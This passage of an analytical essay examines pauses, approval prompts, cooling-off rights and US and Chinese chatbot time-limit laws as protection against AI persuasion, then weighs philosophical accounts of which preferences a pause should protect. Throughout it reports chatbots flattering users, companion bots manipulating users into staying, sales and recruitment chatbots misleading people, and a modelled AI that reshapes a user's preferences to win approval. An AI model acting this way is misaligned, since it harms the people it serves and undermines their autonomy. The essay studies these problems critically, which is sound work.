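The method used by Sharma and colleagues partly explains why people appeared to regret messages but not beliefs. The study treated expressions of regret as a sign that an action had gone against the user's values, but it treated acting on a false belief as itself a sign that the belief had been harmful. It would therefore often not have counted users who sent an AI-drafted message and remained happy with it. It also would not have counted regret that a user felt a week later and never mentioned in the same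 conversation.

There are still reasons to expect the difference. A reply to a message, or the lack of one, can show the sender that it was a mistake, whereas someone who believes in a conspiracy can treat the lack of evidence as part of the cover-up. A chatbot that keeps agreeing makes doubt even less likely. Stanford University (2026) describes research in which overly agreeable AI advice on personal conflicts left users more convinced that they were right, and users preferred it to less agreeable advice. In Claude's feedback data, users also gave above-average ratings to conversations with a moderate or severe potential for distortion. An operator that waits for complaints may therefore miss the users who most need help.

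### Why a right to reverse depends on doubt

For a reversal to protect someone, she has to come to doubt the choice while she can still undo it, and then act on that doubt. If *D* is the share of influenced people who doubt in time and *A* is the share of those doubters who act, the share protected is

*D* × *A*.

Suppose that 30% of the buyers whom the chatbot misled about lead in their water begin to doubt the claim within the 14-day cooling-off period, and half of them cancel. The right to cancel then protects 15% of the misled buyers. Inertia keeps many doubters from acting, and an easier cancellation button could raise the share who cancel. But even if every doubter cancelled, the right would protect only 30%, because the other 70% would still believe that their water contains lead and would keep their filters.

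Salvi and colleagues' experiment gives some idea of what happens when *A* is close to one, because switching took no effort. The number of people who switched therefore depended on how many changed their minds, and most did not, even after a full explanation.

The explanation still changed some minds, which suggests that information could be useful after a sale. An order confirmation could list cheaper models, link to the cancellation page and tell the buyer that the shop's assistant had instructions to promote this filter. Because this intent disclosure would arrive after the sales conversation, it could give unsuspecting buyers a reason to doubt their choice without delaying any orders. The shop would have little incentive to write the disclosure clearly, so a bank or regulator might have to set the wording.

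By contrast, doubt about a sent message may come within seconds, but by then the recipient may have read it. A delay before sending would help only if the doubt would have arisen without the recipient's reaction. The user who wished they had listened to their intuition may have had misgivings before pressing "send", and an hour's wait might have been enough for them to reconsider. Someone who regretted a message only after an angry reply would probably still have sent it an hour later.

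### Where a delay could go when an AI agent acts

An AI agent carries out tasks for a user, such as ordering goods or sending emails, so the user can act on a wish with less effort. On 2 December 2026, OpenAI extended its personal agents, called dots, to more subscribers. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives the example of a dot that detects a price cut on a television the user has just bought and starts a refund request once the user approves.

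Approval is the main safeguard in current designs. OpenAI's *Operator System Card*, about an earlier agent that used a web browser, says the company graded actions by how much harm they could do and how easily someone could reverse them. Operator had to ask for explicit confirmation before steps such as buying something or sending an email. Mistral's *Safety and approvals* describes a similar rule for the company's agent, which stops for approval before it creates, changes, sends, posts or deletes anything in an outside system.

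ChatGPT users can choose how often it asks for approval before taking an action. According to OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT*, the settings range from "Always ask" to "Allow all actions", though some are available only for certain apps and accounts. When ChatGPT needs approval, it shows a card describing the proposed action, which the user can allow or decline. Purchases and emails are among the actions that may need extra review. The guide mentions no minimum time between the request and the action, so the card works like a reconsideration prompt. Users may stop reading it if they see it many times a day.

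These steps mainly protect users from an agent's mistakes. AARP, an American organisation for older people, recalls that Operator spent $31 on a dozen eggs for a newspaper columnist. A clear approval card would probably have prevented that, because the columnist could have seen at once that the price was absurd. But the filter buyer would read "Buy water filter, $900" and approve it, because the agent would be doing what she now wants.

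When the check happens also matters. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) found that agents typically completed a whole task and left users to inspect only the final result. Safety instructions reproduced in *Morae* (2025), a paper about an agent that pauses for users' choices, require an agent to confirm before the last step of a purchase but not before adding items to a basket. This spares users many trivial questions, but the book experiment suggests that much of the steering happens while the system is presenting the options, before anything is added to the basket.

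A delay could go in several places, each of which would give the buyer something different to reconsider:

| Position of the delay | What she could reconsider | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Before the agent searches | Her needs and her budget | An earlier conversation may already have changed them |
| When the agent presents options | The cheaper filters, and whether she needs one at all | The agent may leave out good options or describe them badly |
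| Between approval and payment or sending | The whole decision, after any excitement has passed | The chatbot's influence may outlast the delay |
| After payment | The filter itself, and anything she has learned since | She may never doubt the choice, or may be unable to reverse it |

A developer could base the delay on how hard the action is to undo, using the kind of grading that OpenAI applied to Operator. An agent could order a returnable filter immediately, but hold a message to a former partner for an hour and an irreversible transfer for a day. Urgent messages would need an exception, and users would miss a good price on some purchases while the agent waited.

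The agent would also need a rule for what happens when the hour is up. As with a delayed purchase, inertia makes the message more likely to go out if the agent sends it automatically, and less likely if the user must approve it a second time. A second approval seems better for an angry message late at night, but it would be a nuisance for a routine reply to a plumber.

An agent could also make reversal easier after a purchase. It could remind the buyer two days before her right to cancel expires, show her the council's lead tests and complete the return if she agrees. That would raise both *D* and *A*, since the tests would give her a new reason to doubt her choice and returning the filter would take her almost no effort. The reminder would need to come from an agent that did not recommend the filter and earns nothing from the sale.

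## Laws that require chatbots to interrupt or limit long sessions

Several American states have passed laws that add friction based on how long someone has been talking to a chatbot. The filter buyer would not encounter this friction, because she decided in ten minutes and the strictest time limit in California's laws is an hour. Most of the laws would probably not cover the shop's chatbot anyway, since they exempt bots that businesses use for things like customer service.

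These laws cover companion chatbots, which California defines as AI systems that respond in a human-like way and can meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations. A law can require such a chatbot to keep reminding users that it is not human, suggest a break, or end the session. Users probably already know that the chatbot is not human, and they can ignore a suggested break, so only ending the session makes them stop.

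### What the laws require

New York's rule took effect on 5 November 2025 and protects adults as well as children. New York State Senate's *Notifications* (2025) requires operators to tell users that they are not communicating with a human. Operators must give this notice at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours while it continues, but they need not give the opening notice more than once a day. The notice does not have to suggest a break.

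California's SB 243, *Companion chatbots* (California Legislature, 2025), took effect on 1 January 2026. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must by default remind them at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot is not human. It must tell adults that the chatbot is not human only if a reasonable person would otherwise think they were talking to a human.

California then went further with SB 1119, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 10 September 2026, as Lecher (2026) reported in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*. From 1 July 2027, operators must by default limit minors to one hour per session and two hours per day, according to the text published by CalMatters (2026). Only a parent can change these limits, and they stay in place if no parent's account is linked to the child's. An operator that does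 not determine users' ages must apply the limits to each user until it knows that the user is an adult.

The daily limit covers only the chatbots one operator controls, so a teenager who has used up two hours with one company can continue with another. The law also sets no minimum gap between sessions, so two one-hour conversations separated by a short break would seem to comply.

| Rule | Whom it protects | Reminder that the chatbot is AI | Suggestion to take a break | Hard limit |
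|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York, since November 2025 | All users | At the start and at least every three hours | None | None |
| California's SB 243, since January 2026 | Known minors | At least every three hours | At least every three hours | None |
| California's SB 1119, from July 2027 | Minors | Periodically in long conversations | "Usage reminders", with no set interval | One hour a session and two hours a day, unless a parent changes it |
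| China's draft rules, December 2025 | All users | Yes, with extra reminders for users who show signs of dependence | After two hours of continuous use | Optional, in a mode for minors |

SB 1119 also deletes SB 243's special duties towards minors, including the three-hour reminder. The deletion has no delayed start date, so under California's usual rule it takes effect on 1 January 2027, six months before the new limits do. Unless another provision applies, neither law will require operators to suggest breaks to minors during those six months.

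China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, issued the draft rules, which covered AI services that imitate human personality and offer emotional interaction. The draft also required companion services to provide an easy way to exit and to stop promptly when a user asked to leave.

Twelve American states had passed companion chatbot laws by September 2026 (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026, *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers*). The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were already in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027. All twelve require operators to tell users that they are talking to an AI, some only at the start and others repeatedly. Ten also give minors extra protection.

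New York was one of the two exceptions until 28 October 2026, when Governor Kathy Hochul signed a second law. ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026) reports that the law prohibits a dozen "unsafe" features in conversations with children from 1 January 2027. These features include flattery, encouraging secrecy and suggesting that the chatbot is a real person with emotions.

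### What lawmakers wanted to prevent

Lawmakers designed most of these rules to protect children from self-harm, emotional dependence and overuse. SB 1119 is called Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after using ChatGPT. In the California State Senate's *A Victory for Children*, the legislators who wrote the bill argue that children need protection because more of them are using chatbots, which have been linked to self-harm and suicide. The bill passed the Senate 39 to 0 and the Assembly 64 to 4.

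New York's first law had a broader aim. Flack Broadcasting's *Governor Hochul Announces Safeguards for AI Companions Operating in New York State* reproduces the governor's announcement, which lists the notices under the heading "Interrupt extended use". In Gothamist's *NY lawmakers add disclaimer to AI chatbots*, a New York lawmaker named Bores said that people know they are talking to an AI but start to treat it like a human, and that a reminder interrupts their growing attachment.

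It would therefore be unfair to judge these laws by whether they stop a chatbot from selling a water filter. Some of their provisions also address influence more directly than a timer does. SB 1119 requires operators to take reasonable measures against excessive praise, claims of a special relationship with the child and attempts to discourage breaks. It also requires the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations to be off by default, which should make it harder for the chatbot to build on what a child said last week.

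The rule about discouraging breaks addresses a tactic that companion apps already use. In an experiment from *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), people talked to a chatbot and then said goodbye. Some got a neutral reply, while others got a manipulative one that, for example, implied the chatbot felt neglected or hinted at something they would miss. The manipulative replies increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. A suggestion to take a break may achieve little if the chatbot's next message asks the user to stay.

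Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, says policymakers should avoid regulating time limits, but wants companies to give parents controls that include them. SB 1119 also lets parents change the limit. But if a parent does nothing, the child has a limit under SB 1119 and may have none under Ambrose's approach. Many buyers never get round to cancelling a purchase. If parents similarly leave settings unchanged, whether a limit applies by default could matter more than how many hours it allows.

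It is uncertain whether limiting time would reduce harm. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, followed 981 people for four weeks. Those who used the chatbot more tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it, but they chose how long to talk, so loneliness may have led to heavy use as well as resulted from it. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a trial that assigned 183 people to chat with an AI companion or play word games every day for 21 days. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness, and four weeks after the trial the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion. A three-week trial of assigned use may still not show what happens to the few people who talk to a companion for hours a day.

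### Break reminders in ChatGPT

OpenAI introduced break reminders in August 2025, before New York's or California's rules took effect. Windows Report's *ChatGPT Will Now Ask You to Take Breaks in Long Conversations* describes a pop-up with a notice that the user has been chatting for a while and the question "is this a good time for a break?" The user must dismiss the pop-up to continue, which makes it a reconsideration prompt.

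The idea came out of OpenAI's joint research with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). According to MIT Media Lab's *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, safety researchers were unsure how hard to push for it, and some people at the company thought the study was too small and poorly designed. OpenAI took up the idea months later, after reports of severe effects on some users.

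OpenAI did not say how long a session had to last before the reminder appeared, and said it would keep adjusting the timing. 9to5Mac's *OpenAI updating ChatGPT to encourage healthier use* (2025) reports that OpenAI said it judged success by whether people returned, not by how long they stayed. A reminder that shortens sessions does not hurt that measure as long as people come back. A dependent user who replaces one three-hour session with six half-hour ones would see fewer reminders without using ChatGPT any less.

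OpenAI does not appear to have published data on whether the reminders make people stop sooner or use ChatGPT less. To find out, the company could show them to a random half of heavy users and compare the two groups' total use over the following weeks. Session length alone would be misleading, because people might stop and then start again.

The closest test in everyday chatbot use is *Safety Nudges* (2026), which added risk warnings to participants' own chatbot conversations. All participants used their chatbots first without visible warnings and then with them, so any change could have come from different tasks or from knowing that the study was about chatbot risks. The researchers do not treat the changes as effects of the warnings. They recommend reducing redundant warnings and letting users control how often warnings appear, but a user absorbed in a conversation might use that control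 to see fewer warnings.

### Pop-ups and breaks in gambling

Online gambling is a useful comparison because gamblers, like some chatbot users, can lose track of time, and it offers better data because operators record every bet. In *Is "pop-up" messaging in online slot machine gambling effective as a responsible gambling strategy?* (2014), Auer, Malischnig and Griffiths studied a message that appeared after 1,000 consecutive slot games and asked players whether they wanted to continue. They compared 200,000 sessions from before the site introduced the message with 200,000 from afterwards. Nine times as many players stopped at 1,000 games after the message was introduced, but they were still only about 1% of those who saw it.

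*Testing normative and self-appraisal feedback in an online slot-machine pop-up in a real-world setting* (Auer and Griffiths, 2015) compared two pop-up messages using data from 1.6 million sessions. A simple message stopped 0.67% of players immediately, while one that added information about how other people play and common mistaken beliefs about gambling stopped 1.39%. The fuller message was about twice as effective, but 98.6% of players who saw it kept playing.

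These figures leave out anyone who stopped a few minutes later, so they may understate the benefit. They also come from players who had already played 1,000 games and so were among the hardest people to interrupt. The three-hour notice in a companion app reaches a similar group. If it worked about as well as the simple gambling message, around 7 of every 1,000 users who saw it would leave right away.

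Users cannot click away an enforced break, but it may strengthen their urge to continue. In *Breaks in play*, Blaszczynski, Cowley and colleagues (2016) had 141 students play computer blackjack and then gave them no break, a three-minute break or an eight-minute break. The breaks included no message. Craving to gamble increased with the length of the break, perhaps because the students were waiting to resume an unfinished game.

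That result is a reason to be careful with SB 1119's one-hour limit, which could cut off a conversation in the middle. But the students were waiting to play again within minutes, whereas a child who has used up two hours cannot return to that operator's chatbots until the next day, and craving might fade over a whole evening. An operator could also warn the child ten minutes before the limit so the child can finish the conversation.

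### Reminders that could hurt lonely users

Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who study health and technology, argued in a February 2026 opinion paper that being told a companion is not human may be painful for some people. According to UW-Milwaukee's summary, *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, they argue that people who form relationships with chatbots already know they are talking to software, and that this knowledge does not prevent attachment. The knowledge may even encourage attachment, because people confide in a chatbot that they believe will not judge them or gossip, and confiding increases closeness.

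They add that a reminder could make an isolated person feel lonelier by pointing out that their only source of support is not a person. They fear that in extreme cases it could contribute to suicidal thoughts. They do not oppose all reminders and think the risk is probably lower in less emotional conversations. The American Psychological Association, by contrast, encourages developers to build in regular reminders, according to The State News (2026).

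Bores had already accepted part of the objection, since he said that users know the chatbot is an AI. In his view, the benefit comes from the interruption, so the notice need not tell users anything new. New York's legislators also dropped some of the harshest wording. An earlier State Senate bill would have required the notice to say that the companion was "unable to feel human emotion", but the final law requires only a statement that the user is not communicating with a human.

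Neither point addresses the worry about distress. If the benefit comes from the interruption itself, however, a chatbot could suggest a glass of water or a call to a friend and leave out the reminder that it is not human, which Laestadius and Campos-Castillo think could hurt users. SB 243 requires both a suggested break and that reminder in the same notice, and New York requires only the reminder.

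The objection and the benefit that Bores expects are both plausible but untested. The British experiment with AI labels did not measure loneliness or attachment. A trial could randomly assign users of companion chatbots to receive a reminder that the chatbot is an AI, a suggestion to take a break, both or neither, and then measure their loneliness and the time they spend with other people. The researchers would need a way to get help quickly to anyone who became distressed.

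Hard limits could cause distress too. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers' reliance on companion chatbots, quotes a user who had a panic attack on waking to find the site unavailable. The outage was unexpected, and a limit that children know about in advance may be easier to bear. But SB 1119 makes no exception to its time limits for a child who is upset when the hour ends. The law also requires operators to refer children at risk of suicide or self-harm to a crisis service, and an operator would need to make sure the referral still works after the chat closes.

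### A three-hour clock and a ten-minute conversation

In the persuasion experiments, chatbots changed people's opinions in about ten minutes, much less than the three hours before New York's second notice or SB 1119's one-hour session. New York's first notice comes early enough to affect a persuasive conversation, but it only informs users that they are not talking to a human, and that information made no difference in the British experiment.

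A simple model shows why a time limit may reduce dependence more than persuasion. Suppose that a chatbot arguing for one claim achieves half of its eventual effect in ten minutes, and half of what remains in every ten minutes after that. The share achieved after *t* minutes is

1 − 2^(−*t*/10),

which is 98% after an hour. If a teenager would otherwise have talked for three hours, stopping after one prevents less than 2% of the persuasion. If dependence instead grows in proportion to time, the same limit prevents two-thirds of it. Nobody has measured either curve over several hours, so the figures only illustrate the difference.

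The limit would do more against a chatbot that moves from one subject to another, because it would leave less time for new claims. It might also help when a chatbot keeps confirming someone's false belief, such as that their neighbours are spying on them. A belief that depends on constant reassurance could weaken during an evening away, especially if the person talks to somebody who disagrees. Some of the Claude users who acted on false beliefs that the chatbot had endorsed may have depended on such reassurance, but no study has tested whether breaks would have helped them.

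Time limits also do not cover people who have short, frequent conversations. Someone who talks to a chatbot for 50 minutes twice a day stays under SB 1119's session and daily limits, yet spends almost 12 hours a week with it. A companion chatbot that recommends a product or a political candidate for five minutes each morning would trigger none of the timed rules after the first notice.

Timed notices would have to appear every few minutes to catch a single act of persuasion. At one every ten minutes, a three-hour conversation would contain about 18 notices, and people would probably soon stop reading them. For the filter buyer, it would make more sense to introduce friction when the chatbot first recommends a product or when she goes to pay, however long the conversation has lasted.

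## Which preferences a pause should protect

Even after a well-timed pause, a person may still want what a chatbot persuaded them to want. Suppose an accountant has worked for the same firm for eleven years and wants to stay. After several evenings of talking to a chatbot about how tired he is, he decides to resign and work for himself. His email program holds his resignation letter for a week, but he still wants to quit when the week is over.

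A passing mood is now an unlikely explanation. But whether the pause has worked depends on which of his preferences it should protect. That could be the preference he had before the conversations, the one he has now, the one he would have after informed reflection, or one whose origins he could accept if he learned about them.

### The wish to stay and the wish to leave

If his earlier preference counts, the pause has failed, and a longer one may be justified. The chatbot cannot have shaped a preference he already had, but other influences may have. Perhaps he stayed because his father admired the firm, or because he never looked at other jobs. He also never had to wait a week before deciding to stay.

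Protecting earlier preferences can also block changes that people would later welcome. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) imagine a therapy chatbot that keeps serving the preferences its user, Charlie, had at the start. If Charlie at first endorsed unhealthy patterns of thought, the chatbot would encourage them, even if he would otherwise have come to question them.

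If the accountant's present preference counts, the letter should go out. He is the one who has to live with the result, and he has had a week to reconsider. But this standard offers no protection against influence that outlasts the pause. A recruitment agency that ran the chatbot and earned a fee for everyone who left a job could get around the week-long pause by making the effect last eight days.

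### What he would want if he knew more

The philosopher Richard Brandt proposed in 1979 that a desire is rational if it would survive repeated and vivid exposure to the relevant facts. He called this exposure cognitive psychotherapy. In 1986, Peter Railton asked what a fully informed and rational version of a person would want the actual person to want. His example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk. Lonnie doesn't realise that he is dehydrated and that milk would be hard to digest. A better-informed Lonnie would want him to drink clear fluids.

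Railton's version treats the informed self as an adviser to the actual self, because the two may need different things. For example, an accountant who knew everything about self-employment would not need a trial month, but he might still want his less informed self to take one.

On this view, the accountant needs facts during the week as well as time to think. If the chatbot told him that freelancers in his town earn twice what they really do, he needs the correct figures. He might also need to know how many clients would follow him and whether his tiredness lifted during his last holiday.

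Nobody can show him every relevant fact, so whoever designs the pause has to choose some. That gives the designer some of the power the chatbot had. A list that covered only the risks of self-employment would push him back towards his job, even if every item on it was true.

### Wanting to be moved by a desire

Harry Frankfurt's 1971 theory of the will distinguishes first-order desires, which are desires to do something, such as resign, from second-order desires, which are desires to have a certain desire. In *Frankfurt's Compatibilism*, Sider defines a second-order volition as wanting a particular desire to be your will, meaning the desire that succeeds in making you act.

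Frankfurt's best-known example is an addict who wants a drug but does not want to act on that desire. In a passage quoted in teaching notes from Pomona College, Frankfurt writes that such an addict can say he is moved by "a force other than his own". He contrasts this addict with a "wanton", who may also have conflicting desires but doesn't care which one he acts on.

A pause suits the kind of conflict the addict has. At midnight on Thursday, the accountant might want to send the letter but also wish he were not deciding his career out of resentment. Holding the letter gives him time to act on the second wish. A week later, though, he says he is glad to have become someone who would take the risk. His desires no longer conflict, so Frankfurt's theory gives no reason to stop him.

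The chatbot may have produced that agreement between his wish to resign and his idea of who he wants to be. If it told him every evening that brave people leave, it could have changed both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) describes the objection that manipulation can taint a person's reflective judgements as much as their ordinary desires. Checking the second-order desire against a third-order one doesn't solve the problem, because the third-order desire could have been manipulated too, and so could any desire above it.

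Some philosophers accept this consequence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002), the strictest theories of this type hold that the origin of a person's higher-order attitudes doesn't matter. An addict who doesn't object to her addiction then counts as governing herself, and so would an accountant who is happy to have a wish that a recruitment agency gave him.

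### How he came to want it

John Christman made the history of a desire part of the test. Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes the three conditions from Christman's 1991 paper. Applied to the accountant, they are:

- He did not resist the development of the wish while paying attention to how it developed, or he would not have resisted if he had paid attention.
- Nothing that inhibits self-reflection explains this lack of resistance.
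- His reflection is at least minimally rational and involves no self-deception.

During the week, he might learn how the chatbot persuaded him. If it had only put together the signs of exhaustion he had mentioned, he would probably accept how his preference was formed. He would probably reject it if the chatbot had invented the earnings figure. Learning that a recruitment agency ran the chatbot is harder to judge, because the agency's motive doesn't make the arguments wrong. To find out any of this, he needs something like an intent disclosure or a record of the conversations, which a week's wait alone doesn't provide.

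Christman's test can give a different result from Brandt's and Railton's. A man who reflects freely on accurate information can still make a choice that a fully informed adviser would regret. Christman's conditions allow this mistake because it is his own, while a standard based on informed preference could favour overruling him for his own good.

The man's judgment of the history is hard to rely on because the chatbot has influenced him. In the book experiment, readers who kept a promoted book after learning about the promotion may have approved of how they had chosen, or the promotion may still have been influencing them. Christman's second condition excludes factors that inhibit reflection, but a chatbot can encourage someone to reflect while supplying only one side of the case. Any theory that rules out "interference" has to explain why some influences interfere and others, such as a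 friend's advice, do not. *Personal Autonomy* says that accounts are incomplete if they merely stipulate the difference.

In his later book *The Politics of Persons*, Christman asks whether a person would feel alienated from their way of life after sustained self-reflection, according to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. This version suits repeated checks better than a single pause. The accountant could reconsider his decision after one month and again after six, but somebody else may have his job by then.

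### Whether there is a true preference to find

All of this assumes that careful thought would lead the accountant to a definite answer. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) argue in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* that it need not. They criticise economists who treat inconsistent choices as mistakes and try to work out what the person would have chosen without those mistakes. In their view, these economists picture a perfectly rational self trapped inside a shell of ordinary human psychology, and psychologists have found no such self.

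One of their examples is another experiment on the endowment effect. Students who received a mug and could sell it valued it at a median of $7.12, while students who could choose between a mug and money valued it at $3.12. The difference seems irrational, but the experiment doesn't show which price is correct.

In another experiment they describe, workers chose a snack to receive a week later. Whatever time the snack would arrive, they picked unhealthy ones more often if they chose in the late afternoon, when most were hungrier. The accountant's answer might depend on whether his week of waiting ends on a Friday afternoon or a Monday morning. He would have a second answer, but waiting wouldn't show that it was truer than the first.

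Infante and colleagues then imagine Joe, who picks cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is at the front of the counter. They also imagine SuperReasoner, who has the same tastes and feelings as Joe but unlimited attention, information, intelligence and self-control. He knows exactly how much healthier the fruit is and how much more enjoyable the cake would be. But there may be no formula for weighing health against enjoyment. If reasoning doesn't settle the choice, SuperReasoner makes no error by taking whichever is in front, so he can be as inconsistent as Joe.

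This threatens the informed-preference standard. The accountant could know everything about both careers and still be unable to say how much security he would give up for more free time. His choice might then depend on which career he had discussed last.

Reflection can reveal a conflict between preferences without showing how to resolve it. The statistician Leonard Savage preferred a guaranteed $500,000 to a gamble with a 10% chance of $2.5 million, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing. He also preferred a 10% chance of $2.5 million to an 11% chance of $500,000. These choices conflict under expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice under risk, which Savage had helped to develop. He redescribed the gambles as a draw from 100 lottery tickets, reversed his second choice and felt that he had corrected an error. Reversing his first choice instead would also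 have removed the conflict. Infante and colleagues see no reason to think that the reversal he made was the one correct answer.

They argue that dual-process theory does not support the idea of a rational self, because System 2 may mainly help with problems System 1 cannot solve and need not have a complete set of preferences of its own.

*The Econ within or the Econ above* defends the economists by separating two kinds of rationality. Procedural rationality concerns how someone reasons, while structural rationality concerns whether their attitudes fit together. An economist can ask which preferences would fit together without supposing that a rational self already holds them, which answers the charge of bad psychology. But more than one set of preferences may be coherent, as with Savage's two possible corrections, so coherence alone may not be enough to choose between staying and leaving.

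Infante and colleagues do accept that some mistakes are clear, as when confusing tariffs lead households to pay more than necessary for the same energy. A pause that stops someone from overpaying for an identical water filter, or from relying on an invented salary, does not require finding a hidden self. The criticism is most serious when the chatbot has changed how much someone cares about money, purity or free time.

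Sugden proposes instead to value people's opportunities without asking which preferences lie behind their choices. This approach can still support a pause. The week's wait takes away the accountant's option of resigning today, but it keeps his option of staying, which he might lose as soon as his manager reads the letter.

### An AI that changes the people it serves

Carroll and colleagues used a mathematical model to study the choice of standard. Developers usually train an AI system to maximise a fixed measure of what people want, but in the mathematical model, what people want can change, including through the AI's own actions.

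One example is Bob, whom an AI can turn into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy theories. Bob does not want this at first and rates the first step at −100. Once he has changed, he rates each further step at +100. Suppose doing nothing scores 0 and the AI adds up Bob's ratings over *n* steps. Influencing him at every step then scores

−100 + 100(*n* − 1) = 100(*n* − 2),

which is positive whenever *n* is greater than 2. An AI that maximises Bob's satisfaction at each moment will therefore convert him, although he objected at the start and nobody designed the AI to manipulate him.

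Carroll and colleagues compared eight standards for whose evaluation should count and found a weakness in each:

| Standard | Whose evaluation counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The person's at each moment | Rewards changing people so that they are easier to satisfy |
| Final | The person's at the end | Ignores every earlier objection |
| Initial | The person's at the start | Can lock in early wishes |
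| Natural shifts | The one the person would have had without the AI | Gives up on improvements that the AI could bring |
| Constrained real-time | The person's at each moment, but the AI must not alter how it develops | May leave the AI with almost nothing it can do |
| Myopic | The person's at the next step only | Some influence pays off in one step, and the AI is less capable |
| Privileged | One evaluation chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose it |
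| Unambiguous improvement | Every one the person could come to have | Often only inaction passes |

Protecting the accountant's earlier preference corresponds to the initial standard, and informed reflection is one version of the privileged standard. Developers often train chatbots on people's ratings of finished replies, a practice Carroll and colleagues compare to the final standard. A reply can then get a high rating because it won the rater over, for example with flattery.

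Even the initial standard can lead an AI to change people. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek has always wanted to be a poet but would hate it once he became one. An AI that served his original ambition would encourage him to become a poet and remain one, which would leave him miserable.

The right standard also depends on more than the preferences themselves. Carroll and colleagues point out that a different story with the same numbers can reverse people's intuitions. Bob's numbers would also fit a man who dislikes exercise until an AI coach gets him to take it up, and many people would welcome that influence. Similarly, a record of what the accountant wanted on each date would not show whether the chatbot had misled him or helped him.

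These deliberately simple examples prove that each standard can fail, but do not show how often real systems would fail under it. Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic because people help each other in acceptable ways without a theory of whose preferences count.

They expect designers to face a trade-off between an AI that rarely acts and one that acts on contestable judgements about good influence. A pause involves the same trade-off. The week's delay passes the test of unambiguous improvement only if the accountant who wants to stay and the accountant who wants to leave would both prefer it to no delay. The first would, because it might save his job. The second would lose a week, so the delay fails the test even if that loss is tiny. To justify it, somebody has to weigh a possibly large benefit to one against a small loss to the other.

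### Comparing benefits with costs

Camerer, Issacharoff and colleagues (2003), in *Regulation for Conservatives*, proposed a way of doing this across a population. They call a policy "asymmetrically paternalistic" if it greatly benefits people who make errors and does little or no harm to everyone else. Cooling-off periods were among their examples. A policy passes their test if

*pB* − (1 − *p*)*C* − *I* + *ΔΠ* > 0.

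Here *p* is the share of people who err, *B* is the average benefit to each of them and *C* is the average cost to each of the others. *I* is the cost of running the policy, and *ΔΠ* is the change in firms' profits, both per person.

To see how the test works, leave out the last two terms and suppose that a chatbot misleads 10% of its users, who lose $50 each. A pause costs each of the other 90% half a dollar's worth of time and annoyance. If it reverses a share *r* of the errors, the net gain per user in dollars is

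0.10 × 50*r* − 0.90 × 0.50 = 5*r* − 0.45.

- If the pause reverses 14% of errors, it gains $0.70 and costs $0.45, a net gain of $0.25 per user.
- If it reverses 5%, it gains $0.25 and costs $0.45, a net loss of $0.20 per user.

The pause breaks even at 9%. These figures are invented, but they show that a pause can fail the test even though it helps some people and barely bothers the rest.

The calculation changes if the chatbot also helps some people. Suppose that another 10% of users changed their minds for the better and gained $50 each. If the pause reverses 14% of those decisions too, it removes $0.70 of benefit per user, and the net result falls from a gain of $0.25 to a loss of $0.45. If it reverses only 4% of them, a net gain of $0.05 remains. A regulator therefore needs to know both how many people back out of a decision and which of them were right to do so.

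Whether resigning is an error for the accountant depends on which of his preferences counts. Infante and colleagues complain that Camerer and colleagues give little guidance on how to define or identify people's interests. Resigning is an error by his earlier preference, so the pause might have saved him thousands of dollars, but it is not an error by his present preference, in which case the pause only delayed him by a week.

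The three standards sometimes agree. If the chatbot invented the earnings figure, resigning is probably a mistake by all of them: his earlier preference, the preference he would have if he knew the facts, and the preference whose history he could accept. If the chatbot gave him accurate figures and he came to value his evenings more, only his earlier preference clearly counts against resigning. A compulsory pause is easier to justify as protection against false claims and hidden drawbacks than as protection against changes in what people care about.

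The average burden of a pause can also hide severe harm to a few people, as with waiting periods for abortion. An exception for urgent cases would reduce that harm, although a chatbot could tell a user how to qualify for it.

### Who decides where the friction goes

Friction changes which option people choose, so whoever places it can steer them. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein make a similar point with the example of a cafeteria, which Infante and colleagues borrow. Customers tend to take the food at the front, and the director has to put something there. Similarly, a company designing a form has to decide how many steps each choice requires.

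Suppose the accountant's employer runs its own staff chatbot. Signing up for another two years takes one tap, while resigning takes seven screens, each asking him to think again. If 5% of the people trying to resign who reach each screen give up there, about 30% never finish (1 − 0.95^7 ≈ 0.30). The employer could say they had reconsidered. A recruitment agency could do the opposite by making it easy to resign and slow to withdraw a resignation.

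Thaler calls friction of this kind "sludge". It can look like a safeguard, as with the crypto firms whose 24-hour wait ended without a clear way to leave. Wording can hinder a choice just as extra screens can. "Do you still want to resign?" leaves the decision more open than "List three reasons to stay".

Requiring the same friction for every option would prevent the crudest steering. For example, signing a two-year contract would require the same one-week delay as resigning. But resigning is harder to undo than staying, so a longer delay for resignations would be reasonable if someone other than the employer or the agency sets it.

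An outside body could also contact people who gave up partway through the form and ask whether they are glad they did. If most say they still want to leave but found the form exhausting, the screens were an obstacle. If most say they noticed something they had missed, the screens probably helped them reflect. The answers would not be conclusive, since people tend to justify what they ended up doing, but they would be better evidence than the employer's count of abandoned forms.

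### Friction that people set for themselves

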